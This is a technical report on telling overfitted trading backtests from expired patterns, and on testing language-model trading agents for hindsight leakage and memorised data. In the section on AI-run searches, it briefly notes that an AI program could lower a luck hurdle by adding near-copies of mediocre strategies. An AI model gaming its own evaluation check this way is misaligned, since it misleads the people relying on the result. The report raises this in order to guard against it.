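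| Volatility scaling | Much smaller drawdowns in most tests, at low cost with a simple forecast | The fund takes several large losses at full size | It sells after one bad day and misses the rebound |
| Hidden Markov regime detection | Gives a probability that managers can tie to a decision, and recovers quickly from a fluke | A steady decline goes unnoticed | Any large move, up or down, looks like a crisis |
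| Drift detection | Can catch a failing strategy even when volatility looks normal | Months of losses before an alarm | Staff start to ignore the alarms |
| Online reweighting | Keeps a crisis model ready without predicting when a crisis will come | The old favourite stays in charge | Weight chases whichever model was lucky last week |
| Reinforcement learning for execution | Takes account of how each order affects the rest of the sale | A frozen program repeats calm-market habits | Learning during live trading means costly experiments |
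| Language-model agents | Can respond to news before prices have moved far | Old notes and long gaps between calls | One headline can reverse a position |

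## Testing whether a strategy is fitted to the past

Suppose the managers of the imaginary fund add a return forecast to their volatility rule. The new system buys extra futures after sharp falls, because prices in the past data tended to bounce back. It has a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 in the backtest, then loses money in its first year of trading. The bounces may have been due to chance (a *false pattern*), or they may have been real in calm markets and stopped when the regime changed (an *expired pattern*).

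False and expired patterns can look the same in a year of losses. The fund should discard a false pattern and distrust the search that produced it, but an expired pattern might be worth trading again when the market calms down. A false pattern usually fails as soon as it is tried on new data, even if the market still behaves as it did in the backtest. An expired pattern tends to work for a while after the backtest ends, then fails both for the fund and for others using the same idea.

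More data help to expose a false pattern because luck averages out. If a strategy's true Sharpe ratio is zero, the standard error of its measured annual Sharpe ratio is about 1/√y after y years, which is 0.45 after five years and 0.22 after twenty. But twenty calm years only provide more precise evidence that prices bounce back in calm markets. They contain no information about a crash, so they can't show that the pattern will fail in one.

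| Test | What it checks | False pattern | Expired pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deflated Sharpe ratio | Whether the best result beats what luck would produce across all the versions tried | Detects it, if the count of versions is honest | Does not detect it |
| Probability of backtest overfitting | Whether the winner in one half of the data still ranks well in the other half | Detects it in many cases | Detects it only if the pattern ended within the data |
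| Walk-forward testing | Whether the system earns money in the period after each refit | Detects it, if the designer tries few versions | Detects it if the change falls within the test years |
| Purged cross-validation | Whether forecasts hold up on blocks of data left out of the fitting | Detects it, if the designer tries few versions | Mostly misses it |
| Tests by regime | Whether the system copes with particular crises | Weak, because there are few crises | The best test available, but only for crises that resemble past ones |

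### How good luck can look

A *trial* is one version of a strategy tested on the data, whether or not anyone kept it. With enough trials, one of them will look good by chance. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how good the best trial is likely to look by chance.

They start with N independent strategies whose true Sharpe ratio is zero. Measured over one year, each strategy's Sharpe ratio is roughly a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A designer who keeps the best one is taking the largest of N draws. Over y years the draws shrink by √y, so:

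expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ [(1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))] ÷ √y

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The first Z⁻¹ term is the level that, on average, one of the N draws will exceed. The second term is a little higher because the largest draw is sometimes far above that level. With ten trials and one year of data, the formula gives 1.57.

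An adaptive system has many settings, so the number of trials grows quickly. A designer might try 5 window lengths, 4 retraining intervals, 3 regime counts and 5 volatility targets, which makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 5 = 300 trials. The two Z⁻¹ terms are then 2.71 and 3.03, and their weighted average is 2.90. With five years of data and no skill, the best of the 300 trials would have an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.90 ÷ √5, or about 1.3, which is slightly higher than the fund's 1.2.

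Solving the same formula for y gives the *minimum backtest length*, the number of years at which luck alone would produce a best Sharpe ratio of a given size:

minimum years ≈ (the expression in square brackets ÷ that Sharpe ratio)²

For 300 trials and a Sharpe ratio of 1, the minimum backtest length is 2.90², or 8.4 years. For a Sharpe ratio of 0.5, it is about 34 years. Two years of data allow only 7 independent trials before the expected best Sharpe ratio reaches 1, and five years allow 45. A longer backtest can still be overfitted, so Bailey and colleagues treat the minimum as necessary but not sufficient. Five years of minute-by-minute data are no better for this purpose than five years of daily data, because the error in the Sharpe ratio depends on the number of years, not the number of prices.

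A strategy based on a false pattern can lose money even before trading costs. In simulations by Bailey and colleagues, when a strategy's results did not depend on its earlier ones, the strategies with the best backtests had Sharpe ratios of around 1.7 in those tests and then earned about zero. When cumulative results tended to drift back to a long-run level, the strategies with the best backtests went on to lose money, because the good run that got them selected later reversed. Steady losses therefore don't prove that a pattern was once real.

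### Counting trials that resemble each other

The 300 trials are not really independent. Doubling the volatility target doubles every position and leaves the Sharpe ratio almost unchanged (unless a position limit restricts the increase), so the five targets count as roughly one. That leaves 60 trials and an expected best Sharpe ratio of 1.05. If the retraining intervals and neighbouring window lengths also give similar results, there might be only 15 effective trials, with an expected best of 0.8. Cutting the count by a factor of 20 lowers the expected best by only about 40%, so even a rough count is much more useful than none.

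*Spurious Predictability in Financial Machine Learning* (2026) reports simulations of 500 strategies, none of which had any skill. The best result was on average 3.26 standard errors from zero when the strategies were independent, compared with 0.77 when they were perfectly correlated, which is about what a single strategy would produce.

The trials in a real search are usually partly correlated, and there is no agreed way to work out how many independent trials they amount to. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) used cluster analysis to reduce 2,304 trials to 9 independent ones. Other methods can give quite different answers for the same search. One common formula divides the number of trials, N, by 1 + (N − 1) × the average correlation. For 300 trials that all have a correlation of 0.5 with each other, the formula gives 2. But the expected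 best result from those trials is √0.5 times that from 300 independent trials, which is about what 28 independent trials would produce. Because too low a count can make luck look like skill, the result should be reported for several plausible counts.

An older test, White's Reality Check, doesn't need the count. It first shifts every trial's returns so that none has any advantage over a benchmark such as holding the index. It then resamples the returns many times, using the same days for every trial to preserve the correlations between them, and records the best result each time. If the best actual result beats 95% of these, luck is an unlikely explanation. The test needs data on every trial, as *QuantCortex* (2026) makes clear, so a designer who deleted the failures can't run it.

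### The deflated Sharpe ratio

Bailey and López de Prado (2014), in *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio*, turned the expected best into a test. The first step is to calculate a hurdle, SR₀, by multiplying the expression in square brackets above by the standard deviation of the trials' own Sharpe ratios. The second step compares the winner with that hurdle:

deflated Sharpe ratio = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) ÷ √(1 − skewness × SR + (kurtosis − 1) × SR² ÷ 4)]

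SR is the winner's Sharpe ratio per period (per day, for example), T is the number of returns, and Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. The last square root corrects for returns that are not normally distributed. Strategies with many small gains and a few huge losses have negative skewness and high kurtosis, both of which lower the score.

Gençay (2026), in *What survives honest evaluation?*, applied this to an AI agent that composed about a hundred trading strategies for large US shares, using data from 2017 to 2021. The agent's best strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.69, against 1.15 for holding the shares. With 102 trials on record, the hurdle was 1.21. The strategy beat it by 0.48, which over five years is 1.07 standard errors (0.48 × √5). Φ(1.07) is 0.86, below the customary pass mark of 0.95. If the strategy's true Sharpe ratio were only at the hurdle, a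 result this good would still occur about 14% of the time. From 2022 to 2025, the strategy's Sharpe ratio was 0.18 and it returned 4.7% in total, while holding the shares returned 40.8%.

The test is very hard to pass with little data, so a failure often shows only that there is too little evidence. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) logged 545 trials but had only 139 test days, which raised the Sharpe ratio needed to pass to 0.26 daily, or about 4.1 annualized. Hardly any real strategy would reach that. Even with a single trial, it takes about eleven years of data to distinguish a true annual Sharpe ratio of 0.6 from zero at the usual level of confidence. *How should you discount your backtest PnL?* (2019) gives 43 years for a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 at 99.9% confidence.

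A high score can also be wrong. Gençay planted a strategy that used *look-ahead*, information not available at the time of the simulated decision, in this case the next day's return. The strategy had a Sharpe ratio of 35 and a perfect deflated score of 1.00, and it did even better on the held-out years because they contained the same error. Correcting for luck cannot fix this kind of data contamination. The next section covers a subtler version of the problem, caused by language models that remember the test period.

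### The probability of backtest overfitting

The deflated Sharpe ratio is a test of the winning version's score. To test the selection procedure, researchers can estimate the probability of backtest overfitting, which is how often the version that performs best in one part of the data does worse than average in the rest.

Four blocks of data, A to D, can be split in six ways into two for selection and two for checking. The designer picks the best of the 300 versions on A and B, finds its rank among all 300 on C and D, and repeats this for the other five splits. If the chosen version ranks in the bottom half in three of the six splits, the probability of overfitting is 50%, the same as for picking a version at random. The usual test has 16 blocks, which gives 12,870 splits. The online textbook *Backtesting and Validation* recommends rejecting a strategy if the probability exceeds 5%.

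In one of Gençay's experiments, an AI agent searched for strategies across 39 funds that hold shares, bonds, commodities and currencies. The probability of overfitting, calculated before anyone looked at the held-out data, was 80%. That would have been a useful warning, because when the agent's strategy was tested on that data, its Sharpe ratio fell from 0.37 to −0.23.

But the strategy that fell from 1.69 to 0.18 had only a 1% probability of overfitting. Most of the other candidates were losing money, so the winner kept its rank among them even as its profits nearly vanished. The test compares versions with each other, so a low probability means the search picked the best version available, which may still be worthless. The test also shuffles the order of events. If the first half of the data is calm and the second half turbulent, most splits mix the two, and the result describes a market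 that alternates between them.

### Walk-forward testing

A walk-forward test keeps events in order. The designer fits the system on 2010 to 2014 and runs it on 2015, then fits it on 2011 to 2015 and runs it on 2016, and so on. Together, the test years form one long record, which can show when a pattern stopped working. The method suits an adaptive system because the refits happen as they would have in real trading.

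Repeating the test makes a lucky result more likely, and, as Bailey and colleagues point out, holding data out does not account for the number of trials. If a designer puts all 300 versions through a walk-forward test from 2015 to 2025 and keeps the best, luck alone gives that version an expected Sharpe ratio of 2.90 ÷ √11, or about 0.87. A better procedure is to choose among the 300 versions again within each fitting window and record only how the chosen version does in the following year. The whole procedure then counts as one trial, but if the designer dislikes the result, changes something and runs it again, that adds another.

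The other weakness is that history happened only once, so the test covers the pandemic at just one stage of the system's development, with whatever data the system had then. Appiah and colleagues' forecasts suggested that it can matter a great deal whether a model still had 2008 in its data at the start of 2020.

### Cross-validation with purging and an embargo

Cross-validation makes more use of the same data. The designer leaves out one block, fits the model on everything before and after it, tests the model on that block, and repeats this for each block. In financial data, however, information leaks between neighbouring blocks. *Purging* and the *embargo*, two precautions that López de Prado popularised, remove the training examples most likely to leak information about the test block.

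Suppose a model forecasts volatility over the next 20 trading days, and the test block runs from April to June 2025. The outcome for a training example from 25 March includes most of April, so the model would be learning from the test period. Purging removes every training example whose outcome overlaps the block. The embargo also removes examples from just after the block, because the model's inputs in early July still include June's prices. A ten-day embargo might be enough for a model that uses the past week's prices. With a 250-day window, the inputs include prices from the test block for almost a year afterwards, and an embargo that long removes a lot of training data.

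Another version, *combinatorial* purged cross-validation, leaves out several blocks at once. With six blocks and two left out each time, there are 15 combinations, which combine into five complete test histories instead of one. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) reports that, in experiments on artificial data, this method was effective at separating real forecasting ability from selection bias.

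The method works best for a model with a fixed relation between inputs and outcomes. It poorly simulates a system whose weights or memory depend on the order of events, because it fits the system on later data and tests it on earlier data. This also makes it unlikely to reveal that a pattern has expired, because the model has already been fitted to data from after the pattern stopped holding.

### Tests by regime

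If all the data come from one regime, none of these methods will show that a pattern depends on that regime. For example, *Hard to Fool* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test of 232 simple daily trading rules. Four passed the first round, including buying after a 20-day decline and buying after a 20-day rise, which can't both be useful signals. All four rules bought in years when prices mostly rose. The three that went on to the next period all failed. Testing a rule together with its opposite takes little effort and would catch many such cases.

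A designer can test a strategy by leaving a whole crisis out of the data used to fit it. For example, the designer fits the system without the first half of 2020, runs it through those months, and then does the same for 2008, 2023 and 2025. The designer has to remove the whole episode because, if only random days are missing, the system can learn about the crisis from the days on either side. The main limit is that there are few crises to test on. A worthless strategy with an even chance of making money in each would get through all four 1 time in 16, so about 19 of 300 independent strategies of this kind would pass. Another limit is that the designer knows what happened in 2020 and has probably built the system with it in mind.

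**Replaying a named shock** means feeding the finished system, with its current settings and positions, the actual prices, spreads and order-book depth of April 2025 in sequence. The replay is meant to show how much the system would sell, how much that would cost and how large the drawdown would be, rather than whether the strategy is profitable. For the imaginary fund, it should charge 5.4 basis points for the $60 million sale instead of the 2.1 of a normal week. Designers can also make the shock worse, perhaps by doubling the spreads or removing the rebound. But the replayed prices don't react to the fund's own selling, and a system that copes with April 2025 may still fail in a crisis like March 2020, when trading costs were much higher.

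A designer can create thousands of alternative histories by reshuffling blocks of past days or by drawing from a model such as the two-state hidden Markov model. These simulations give a range of possible drawdowns instead of one. But short blocks break up slow declines, and a model can produce only the kinds of turbulence its designer put in.

Simulation is more reliable for testing the search itself. Bailey and colleagues generated about four years of random daily prices and looked for the best monthly trading rule among 8,800 combinations of entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27. A standard test that ignored the search gave a probability of less than 1% that the rule's true Sharpe ratio was below zero, even though the prices contained no pattern. If the fund's 300-version search also finds a Sharpe ratio of about 1.2 in random prices,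 then a ratio of 1.2 in real prices is little evidence that the strategy works.

Looking at crises separately can also expose a bad adaptive rule. One strategy in Zhang's study sold options that insured against same-day falls in an S&P 500 fund, and it made money on 95% of days before costs. A rule to stop trading after any day with a move of 1% or more made the results worse. The big losses came on the first day of a shock, which usually followed a calm day, so the rule rarely avoided them. It also missed the next day, when the price of insurance had risen and selling it was most profitable.

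### What happened to strategies after launch

Banks use backtests to sell rule-based strategies to large investors. Each strategy has a launch date, so researchers can compare its backtest with its live performance after launch. According to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) did this for 215 strategies, which they selected from a database of about 3,000 because they had enough data. The backtests averaged 10.7 years and the live records 4.6 years.

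LeCompte's *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products* reports that the median Sharpe ratio of 215 alternative beta strategies was 1.20 in backtests and 0.31 live. Only 18 of them matched or beat their backtests, and 65 had negative Sharpe ratios, according to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies*. The most complex strategies lost over 30 percentage points more of their Sharpe ratio than the simplest, as one would expect if strategies with more settings had gone through more trials.

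Wiecki and co-authors (2016) reached a similar conclusion with strategies that users had built on the online platform Quantopian. A backtest's Sharpe ratio was almost useless for predicting later performance, and the more backtests a user had run, the further later performance fell short of the backtest. The link to the number of backtests suggests false patterns, since there is no obvious reason why running more backtests would make a real pattern stop working sooner.

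A 2019 follow-up by Suhonen and Lennkh appears more favorable to the banks. LeCompte's summary, *Alternative Beta Live*, gives an excess return of 0.80% a year and a Sharpe ratio of 0.88 for 349 strategies from 2008 to 2017. But those two numbers imply a volatility of less than 1%, which suggests that they describe a mix of many strategies whose gains and losses offset one another. The equity strategies had a Sharpe ratio of only 0.21, though weak strategies can still be useful in combination.

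The largest study, Liu's *Evaluating Structured Strategy Backtests* (2026), tries to separate the two faults. It covers 1,726 strategies that ten institutions launched between 2009 and 2025. After scaling them all to 10% volatility, Liu found that the average return fell from 4.1% in the last year of the backtest to 1.0% in the first year live, equivalent to a drop in the Sharpe ratio from 0.41 to 0.10. These figures exclude trading costs and strategies that the institutions never launched, so investors probably did worse.

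Liu then compared each strategy with others of the same type. If a momentum strategy fails while other momentum strategies do well, its backtest was probably overfitted. If they all fail, the market regime is a more likely cause. Strategies whose backtests were 10 percentage points better in the final year earned about 1.4 points more in their first live year, but only 0.3 points more relative to similar strategies. Liu concludes that the backtests mostly reflected good conditions for that type of strategy before launch, rather than the merits of the individual strategy.

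The timing of launches fits this. The fifth of strategies that launched after the weakest conditions for their type improved by about 0.8 percentage points, while those that launched after the strongest conditions got worse by roughly 3.5 to 4.5 points. The evidence for this is less solid than Liu suggests. With type and launch year held constant, the effect on the overall decline disappears. Relative to similar strategies, the estimate is positive, which by Liu's definition means a smaller decline after good conditions. Investors have reason to be wary of a strategy that launches after a boom, but the evidence doesn't support a formula as precise as the one Liu proposes, which discounts the backtest by 5 percentage points for each standard deviation of unusually good conditions.

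Researchers have not settled how much of the usual decline comes from each fault. Liu, who works for an asset manager, mostly blames the regime. Falck and co-authors, whom Liu cites, studied strategies from academic papers and found that returns fell by about 43% after publication, mainly because of overfitting. Both could be right, since banks choose when to launch a product, while academics need something new to publish.

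### When AI does the searching

Until recently, running hundreds of trials took a person some effort. In Gençay's follow-up study, *Can a search hold its own bar?* (2026), a search through a hundred candidate strategies cost $2 to $7 and took 30 to 80 minutes. A person may see only the final result and not know how many failures came before it.

The follow-up compared two kinds of search. Ordinary searches returned the strategy with the best backtest, while the others recalculated the luck hurdle after every trial and could return nothing if no strategy cleared it. All 16 ordinary searches returned a strategy, but 36 of the 37 searches with a hurdle returned nothing. On held-out data from later years, none of the selected strategies had a Sharpe ratio clearly different from zero, including the one that cleared the hurdle. The AI program must not be free to manipulate the hurdle, which it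 could lower by adding near-copies of mediocre strategies to reduce the spread of results.

The hundred candidates were also very similar. They were equivalent to 6 to 8 independent strategies by one measure and 14 to 32 by another. A search that stopped once the hurdle exceeded the best result reached the same conclusion after 8 or 9 trials, so searching longer added little.

Checking the winner on a second set of data is not enough either. In one of Zhang's searches, a language model proposed selling same-day options on a fund of large technology shares on Mondays and Tuesdays. The strategy's Sharpe ratio was 2.94 in the first period and 3.34 in the second, which contained only 43 trades. Most researchers would have been happy to trade on those results, but the ratio was only 0.26 in a final period whose data Zhang's system could open just once.

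These results leave open whether AI can find good strategies. Gençay used GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which are not among the strongest current models, and the held-out periods were too short to confirm a moderate Sharpe ratio. In the earlier study, five repeated searches all found strategies that made money on held-out data, with Sharpe ratios of 0.59 to 0.70. All five failed the deflated test. They may still have had some value without reflecting skill, but simply holding the same shares would have given a ratio of 0.60. In Zhang's study, two of the roughly two dozen research campaigns passed every test set in advance. One of these campaigns found that the shares that fell most on days of market-wide crashes tended to recover.

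Published studies rarely provide enough information to tell whether a strategy is fitted to the past. Zhang's audit, *Short Windows, Unmodelled Costs, Unknown Cutoffs* (2026), examined 75 papers that test language models on trading. Only seven adjusted their results for the number of trials. Another 23 gave a count, but 13 of those had only repeated one configuration with different random seeds, which measures how much results vary between runs, not how widely the researchers searched. The median test lasted 12 months. Language models coded the papers for the audit, but a script checked their quotations and a second coder agreed with about nine in ten of the judgements about trials.

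Some papers disclose the problem. *VST* (2026) reports a median Sharpe ratio of 0.71 for the top 20 of 852 portfolios from an automated search, and states that picking the top 20 inflated the figure. The full correction was not possible because the study's records contained only summary scores, not the returns behind them.

### The case for complex models

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Kelly, Malamud and Zhou, 2024) argues that extra parameters can improve forecasts, despite the risk of overfitting. In its theory and tests, a model with far more parameters than data points can forecast returns better out of sample than a small one, provided that it uses *shrinkage*, which pulls all the parameters towards zero. A small model misses most of the true relation between predictors and returns, while shrinkage keeps the large one from fitting all the noise in the data.

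Nagel (2025) replies in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* that complexity explains little of the success in this example. With only twelve months of training data, the large model can't learn much about what drives returns. Its forecasts are close to an average of recent returns, scaled down when markets are volatile, and this simple strategy happened to do well in the period tested.

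The theory is consistent with the arithmetic of selection. A large model fitted once, with shrinkage chosen in advance, counts as one trial. Trying every combination of seven yes-or-no settings on a simple rule counts as 128 trials, and the best of them has an expected Sharpe ratio of about 2.6 over one year by luck alone. So a reviewer should worry more about how many versions someone compared before choosing a model than about how many parameters it has. In practice the two often go together, because complex models offer more choices to try.

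### The record a reviewer should demand

The person approving the imaginary fund's new system can't judge a Sharpe ratio of 1.2 without knowing how it was produced. The most important document is a log of every trial, including failures, crashes and ideas the designer abandoned after a quick look. It should contain each version's daily returns, which are required to calculate both the Reality Check and the probability of overfitting. Zhang's system links the log entries so that deleting or editing one later breaks the chain, and it rejects near-copies before they use up a trial. The log should also identify the backtesting software, because *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026) reports that the same strategy can have materially different Sharpe ratios in different programs. If part of the log is missing, no formula can replace it, and the reviewer should treat the backtest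 only as a description of the past.

The fund also needs a final sample that nobody has used. The designer should fix the settings, trading costs and pass mark first, then open the sample only once. In Zhang's system, even a test run that crashes halfway through counts as using the sample. If the fund fails the test, adjusts a setting and tries again, the sample has helped choose the settings and is no longer an independent test. For a system meant for volatile markets, the final sample should also include some volatility. This may mean setting aside a crisis that the designer would have liked to learn from, which is a real loss because there are so few.

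Finally, before the first trial, the designer must write down why the pattern exists and why it should last, because it is easy to invent a story for any pattern after finding it. For the bounces after sharp falls, the reason might be that volatility-control funds and indebted investors have to sell quickly, which pushes prices too low for a few days and rewards buyers. A reason stated in advance narrows the search, and if there is only one version to test, the luck hurdle falls to zero. The reason may still be wrong. Gençay tested a trading signal that a human trader had specified in advance, and it lost 13% over nine years.

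A good reason also indicates what would end the pattern. If the bounces come from forced selling, they should shrink when volatility-control funds hold fewer shares or when more traders wait to buy from them. The fund can monitor both, and may be able to reduce its positions before losses show that the pattern has ended.

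## Testing language-model trading agents without hindsight

Keeping a final sample of data unseen until the last test protects a backtest from its designer's hindsight, but not from information in a language model's training data. If the sample covers 2022, the training data probably includes thousands of articles about which shares rose and fell that year. Many backtests also match headlines to prices by date instead of by the minute, so the agent can trade on news before it was published. The simulator may also fill orders at prices the agent could not have got, and this error grows in volatile markets.

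*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 18 studies for these and similar problems. None fully documented when its information became available, what its models might remember, how it chose its shares or what trading would have cost. For example, FinCon, a multi-agent system, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods. Nobody could have known at the start of the test which companies would qualify. Missing documentation doesn't prove a result wrong. Xu and colleagues also picked the studies by hand, so their counts don't describe the whole field.

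### What the model remembers

A model's *training cutoff* is the date at which its training data end. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (beta means market exposure), Wang (2026) measured what models remember from before their cutoffs. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, how individual shares moved over 20-day periods in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its guesses and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 would be a perfect ordering and 0 no relation. It got the direction right 75% of the time, against 53% for always guessing the more common direction. For periods after its cutoff, the correlation fell to 0.25, with a confidence interval that includes zero.

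Forecasts with a correlation near 0.69 would be very profitable, so a backtest on 2022 could show excellent returns even if the agent had no skill. Surprisingly, the agents' profits showed little sign of such an advantage. Wang ran 43 pairs of tests that differed only in whether the agent saw real names and dates. Returns were 1.3 percentage points higher when it did, but market exposure was also higher in 38 of the pairs, and stock picking was no better.

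Memory can still change what an agent does. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, gave a model only prices, volumes and figures calculated from them. When given the real stock codes, the model justified one purchase by calling the company a "liquor leader", which it could only have known from its training. When aliases replaced the codes, it cited only recent returns and volatility. In a version with no market data, it traded when given real codes, losing 0.16%, and stayed in cash when given aliases.

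A designer can either test only on data from after the model's training cutoff or hide the names and dates in the data. Testing after the cutoff excludes hindsight more reliably, but it leaves little data. With 82 trading days, the standard error of an annual Sharpe ratio is about 1.75 (1 ÷ √0.325), so almost no realistic result could be distinguished from chance. The test period also has to start again with each new model.

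Hiding companies' identities allows longer tests, but models can sometimes still identify them. Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify disguised Chinese shares. The best model included the right company in its five guesses 10% of the time, compared with less than 2% for random guesses among 300 companies. No model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases. Market-wide events are harder to disguise. In 2020 the S&P 500 lost a third of its value in 23 trading days, and a model can probably identify the year from such a fall.

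### When a headline becomes public

Many companies report their results just after the US market closes at 16:00. If a backtest matches news to prices by date, it pairs a headline from 16:05 with the closing price from five minutes earlier.

Wang tested the effect with a simple rule on 2026 data. The rule buys a share for one day after a headline reports that the company beat estimates or raised its outlook, and sells short (bets on a fall) after a miss or a cut. The table shows the average profit per trade in basis points.

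| | News matched by date, trade at that day's close | News by publication time, trade at the next open |
|---|---|---|
| All trades | +32.0 (444 trades) | −6.7 (458 trades) |
| The 178 headlines from after the close | +103.0 | −8.3 |

On a $10,000 position, an apparent profit of $32 per trade becomes a loss of $6.70. If each late headline led to one trade, those trades earned about 18,300 basis points in total (178 × 103.0). That is more than the 14,200 the rule earned overall, so the other trades lost money even in the flawed backtest.

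The false profit comes from trading on the evening's news at a price from before the news. Wang also gave two models the evening headlines early but filled their orders at the next open. Their returns did not improve, because the opening price already reflected the news. A reviewer therefore needs to know when the agent saw each headline and at what price it could trade.

An agent's supposed advantage is acting on news before prices have moved far. Wang's agents traded at the next open, too late to test this, so Wang used hourly prices to estimate what a faster agent might earn. For ten heavily covered companies, shares moved 0.40% in the direction of earnings and outlook news within about an hour. A trade made then and held until the next day's close would have earned another 0.41% after costs. That estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero, but it is large enough that the data don't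 rule out a useful profit.

### Ninety-one runs in three markets

Wang's main experiment covers a rising market (January to November 2026), a long decline (2022), and a crash and rebound (2020). Each agent starts with $100,000 and can hold up to ten of 56 large US companies. After every fifth trading day, the program sends the model a summary of market conditions, its holdings, and price indicators and up to three recent headlines for each share. The program leaves out anything published after the close. Orders fill at the next open, at a cost that rises with the overnight price move and the size of the order.

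Agents trade each period both with real names and "blind". In blind runs, aliases replace company names, numbers replace dates, and prices are rescaled to start at 100. The six models completed 91 runs, many of which differed only in the *random seed*, a number that determines the aliases in a blind run. The table shows average returns in the blind runs.

| | Blind runs per period | 2026 | 2022 | 2020 |
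|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6 | +7.8% | −3.7% | +0.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4 | +6.3% | −8.4% | +13.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 | +7.2% | −5.3% | +16.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1 | +8.1% | +0.4% | +25.4% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1 | +2.4% | +1.4% | +7.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | −0.6% | −1.6% | +10.6% |
| Trend-following rule | – | +19.0% | −5.9% | +67.4% |
| All 56 shares, equal amounts | – | +11.4% | −12.4% | +40.1% |
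| S&P 500 fund | – | +12.1% | −18.6% | +17.2% |

All six models lost less than the index in 2022, but they held only 44% of their money in shares on average that year. Holding so little in shares would have limited their losses whichever shares they picked, so the result is not evidence of skill in picking them.

To separate the two, Wang split each run's return into exposure to the market, small companies, growth companies and recent winners, plus an alpha. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant, but that alone is weak evidence. A single run's alpha has a standard error of about 7.2% a year, so it would have to exceed roughly 14% to be significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a confidence interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which barely includes positive values.

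In the median run, exposures accounted for 78% of the return, with gains and losses both counted by their absolute size. For example, if exposures earned 7 points and stock picking lost 2, the exposures' share would be 7 ÷ (7 + 2), or 78%.

Individual trades provide more data and support the same conclusion. Wang compared each of 9,101 purchases and sales with the same trade in a random company from the same industry on the same day. The average run ranked at the 54th percentile, compared with the 50th expected from no skill. The shares that agents sold beat the index by 0.32% over the next five days.

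The headlines didn't help either. The five models that traded regularly favoured companies with good news, but good news had almost no relation to the following week's returns. When Wang removed the headlines from two models' prompts, or replaced them with headlines about the wrong companies, the models' returns did not change measurably.

The trend-following rule beat every model's average in 2026 and 2020, but Wang tried five simple rules, and the other four returned between −6.5% and +4.9% in 2026, less than most of the models. So the experiment doesn't show that simple rules generally beat language models. A designer who picked trend following after seeing the results would be selecting the best of several trials.

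### The 2020 crash and the cash rule

On average, the agents held 69% of their money in shares at the market's peak on 19 February 2020, 14% at the low on 23 March, and only 42% by the end of June, after most of the rebound. Selling protected them as the market fell. In the blind runs of the two models used for the headline tests, the agents lost about 17% between the peak and the low, half as much as the index. But they sold much of their holdings near the bottom and were slow to buy back.

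The agents were much better at following an instruction. In a smaller study with nine stocks and index funds, Wang told GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash whenever the program rated the market "uncertain" or "risk-off". The proportion held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by 30.3 percentage points on average, and the largest drawdown shrank by 9.4 percentage points. The effect on returns was too uncertain to measure.

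A plain instruction to always hold 30% in cash had a similar effect, raising the return by 11.9 points in 2022 and lowering it by 21.4 points in 2020. None of the rules made the model better at choosing shares.

However, a single simple rule is an easy test. *LiveMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on a hierarchy of trading rules, and GPT-5.4 passed the hard ones only 68% of the time. Essential limits, such as volatility scaling, therefore belong in ordinary code.

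Wang's results are limited to small and mid-size models, not the strongest of late 2026. The models made one decision a week, without tools or long-term memory, so the results provide little evidence about faster or more elaborate agents.

The 56 companies are also large today, which makes portfolios of them look better against the index in 2020. Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the index by 8 points that year, but buying equal amounts of all 56 stocks would have beaten the index by 23. This bias should have raised the agents' alphas, so it can't explain why those alphas were so poor.

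### Longer tests and stronger models

Three other benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (Li, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces FinSABER, which covers two decades and includes companies that were later delisted. The paper tests two agent designs, FinMem and FinAgent, mostly with models from the GPT-4o family, so its results are outdated as a measure of model ability.

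The rerun is still useful as a check on early claims. FinMem's developers had reported a 62% gain on Tesla shares between October 2022 and April 2023. In the rerun, FinMem gained 20% with GPT-4o-mini and 5% with the larger GPT-4o. Both results beat holding the shares, which lost 20%. In the long test, however, neither design had a significant alpha, even though the models' training data probably covered much of the period, which should have helped their results.

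Li, Kim and colleagues conclude that the agents were too cautious in good years and too aggressive in bad ones. In years when the S&P 500 gained at least 20%, FinAgent's Sharpe ratio was 0.12, compared with 0.61 for buying and holding. The evidence on bad years is thinner because the study counted as bad only years with a loss of at least 20%. Probably only 2008 qualified, since 2022 narrowly missed. Wang's agents held a lot of cash in 2022 and were not very aggressive, so the aggression may come from the two designs rather than from language models in general.

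*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) avoids the memory problem by testing models on 20 large US companies from March to June 2025, a period chosen to fall after the models' training cutoffs. Its summary says most models struggle to beat buy and hold, yet 8 of the 13 in its results table did so. The margins were small. The best model returned 2.5%, compared with 0.4% for buy and hold, and these figures leave out trading costs. Repeated runs of one leading model, Kimi-K2, had a standard deviation of 1.7 points, so luck could explain much of the gap.

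In a separate comparison, every model trailed buy and hold from January to April 2025 and beat it from May to August. But Xu and colleagues found conflicting dates for these extra tests, so it is unclear whether all of them fall after the cutoffs.

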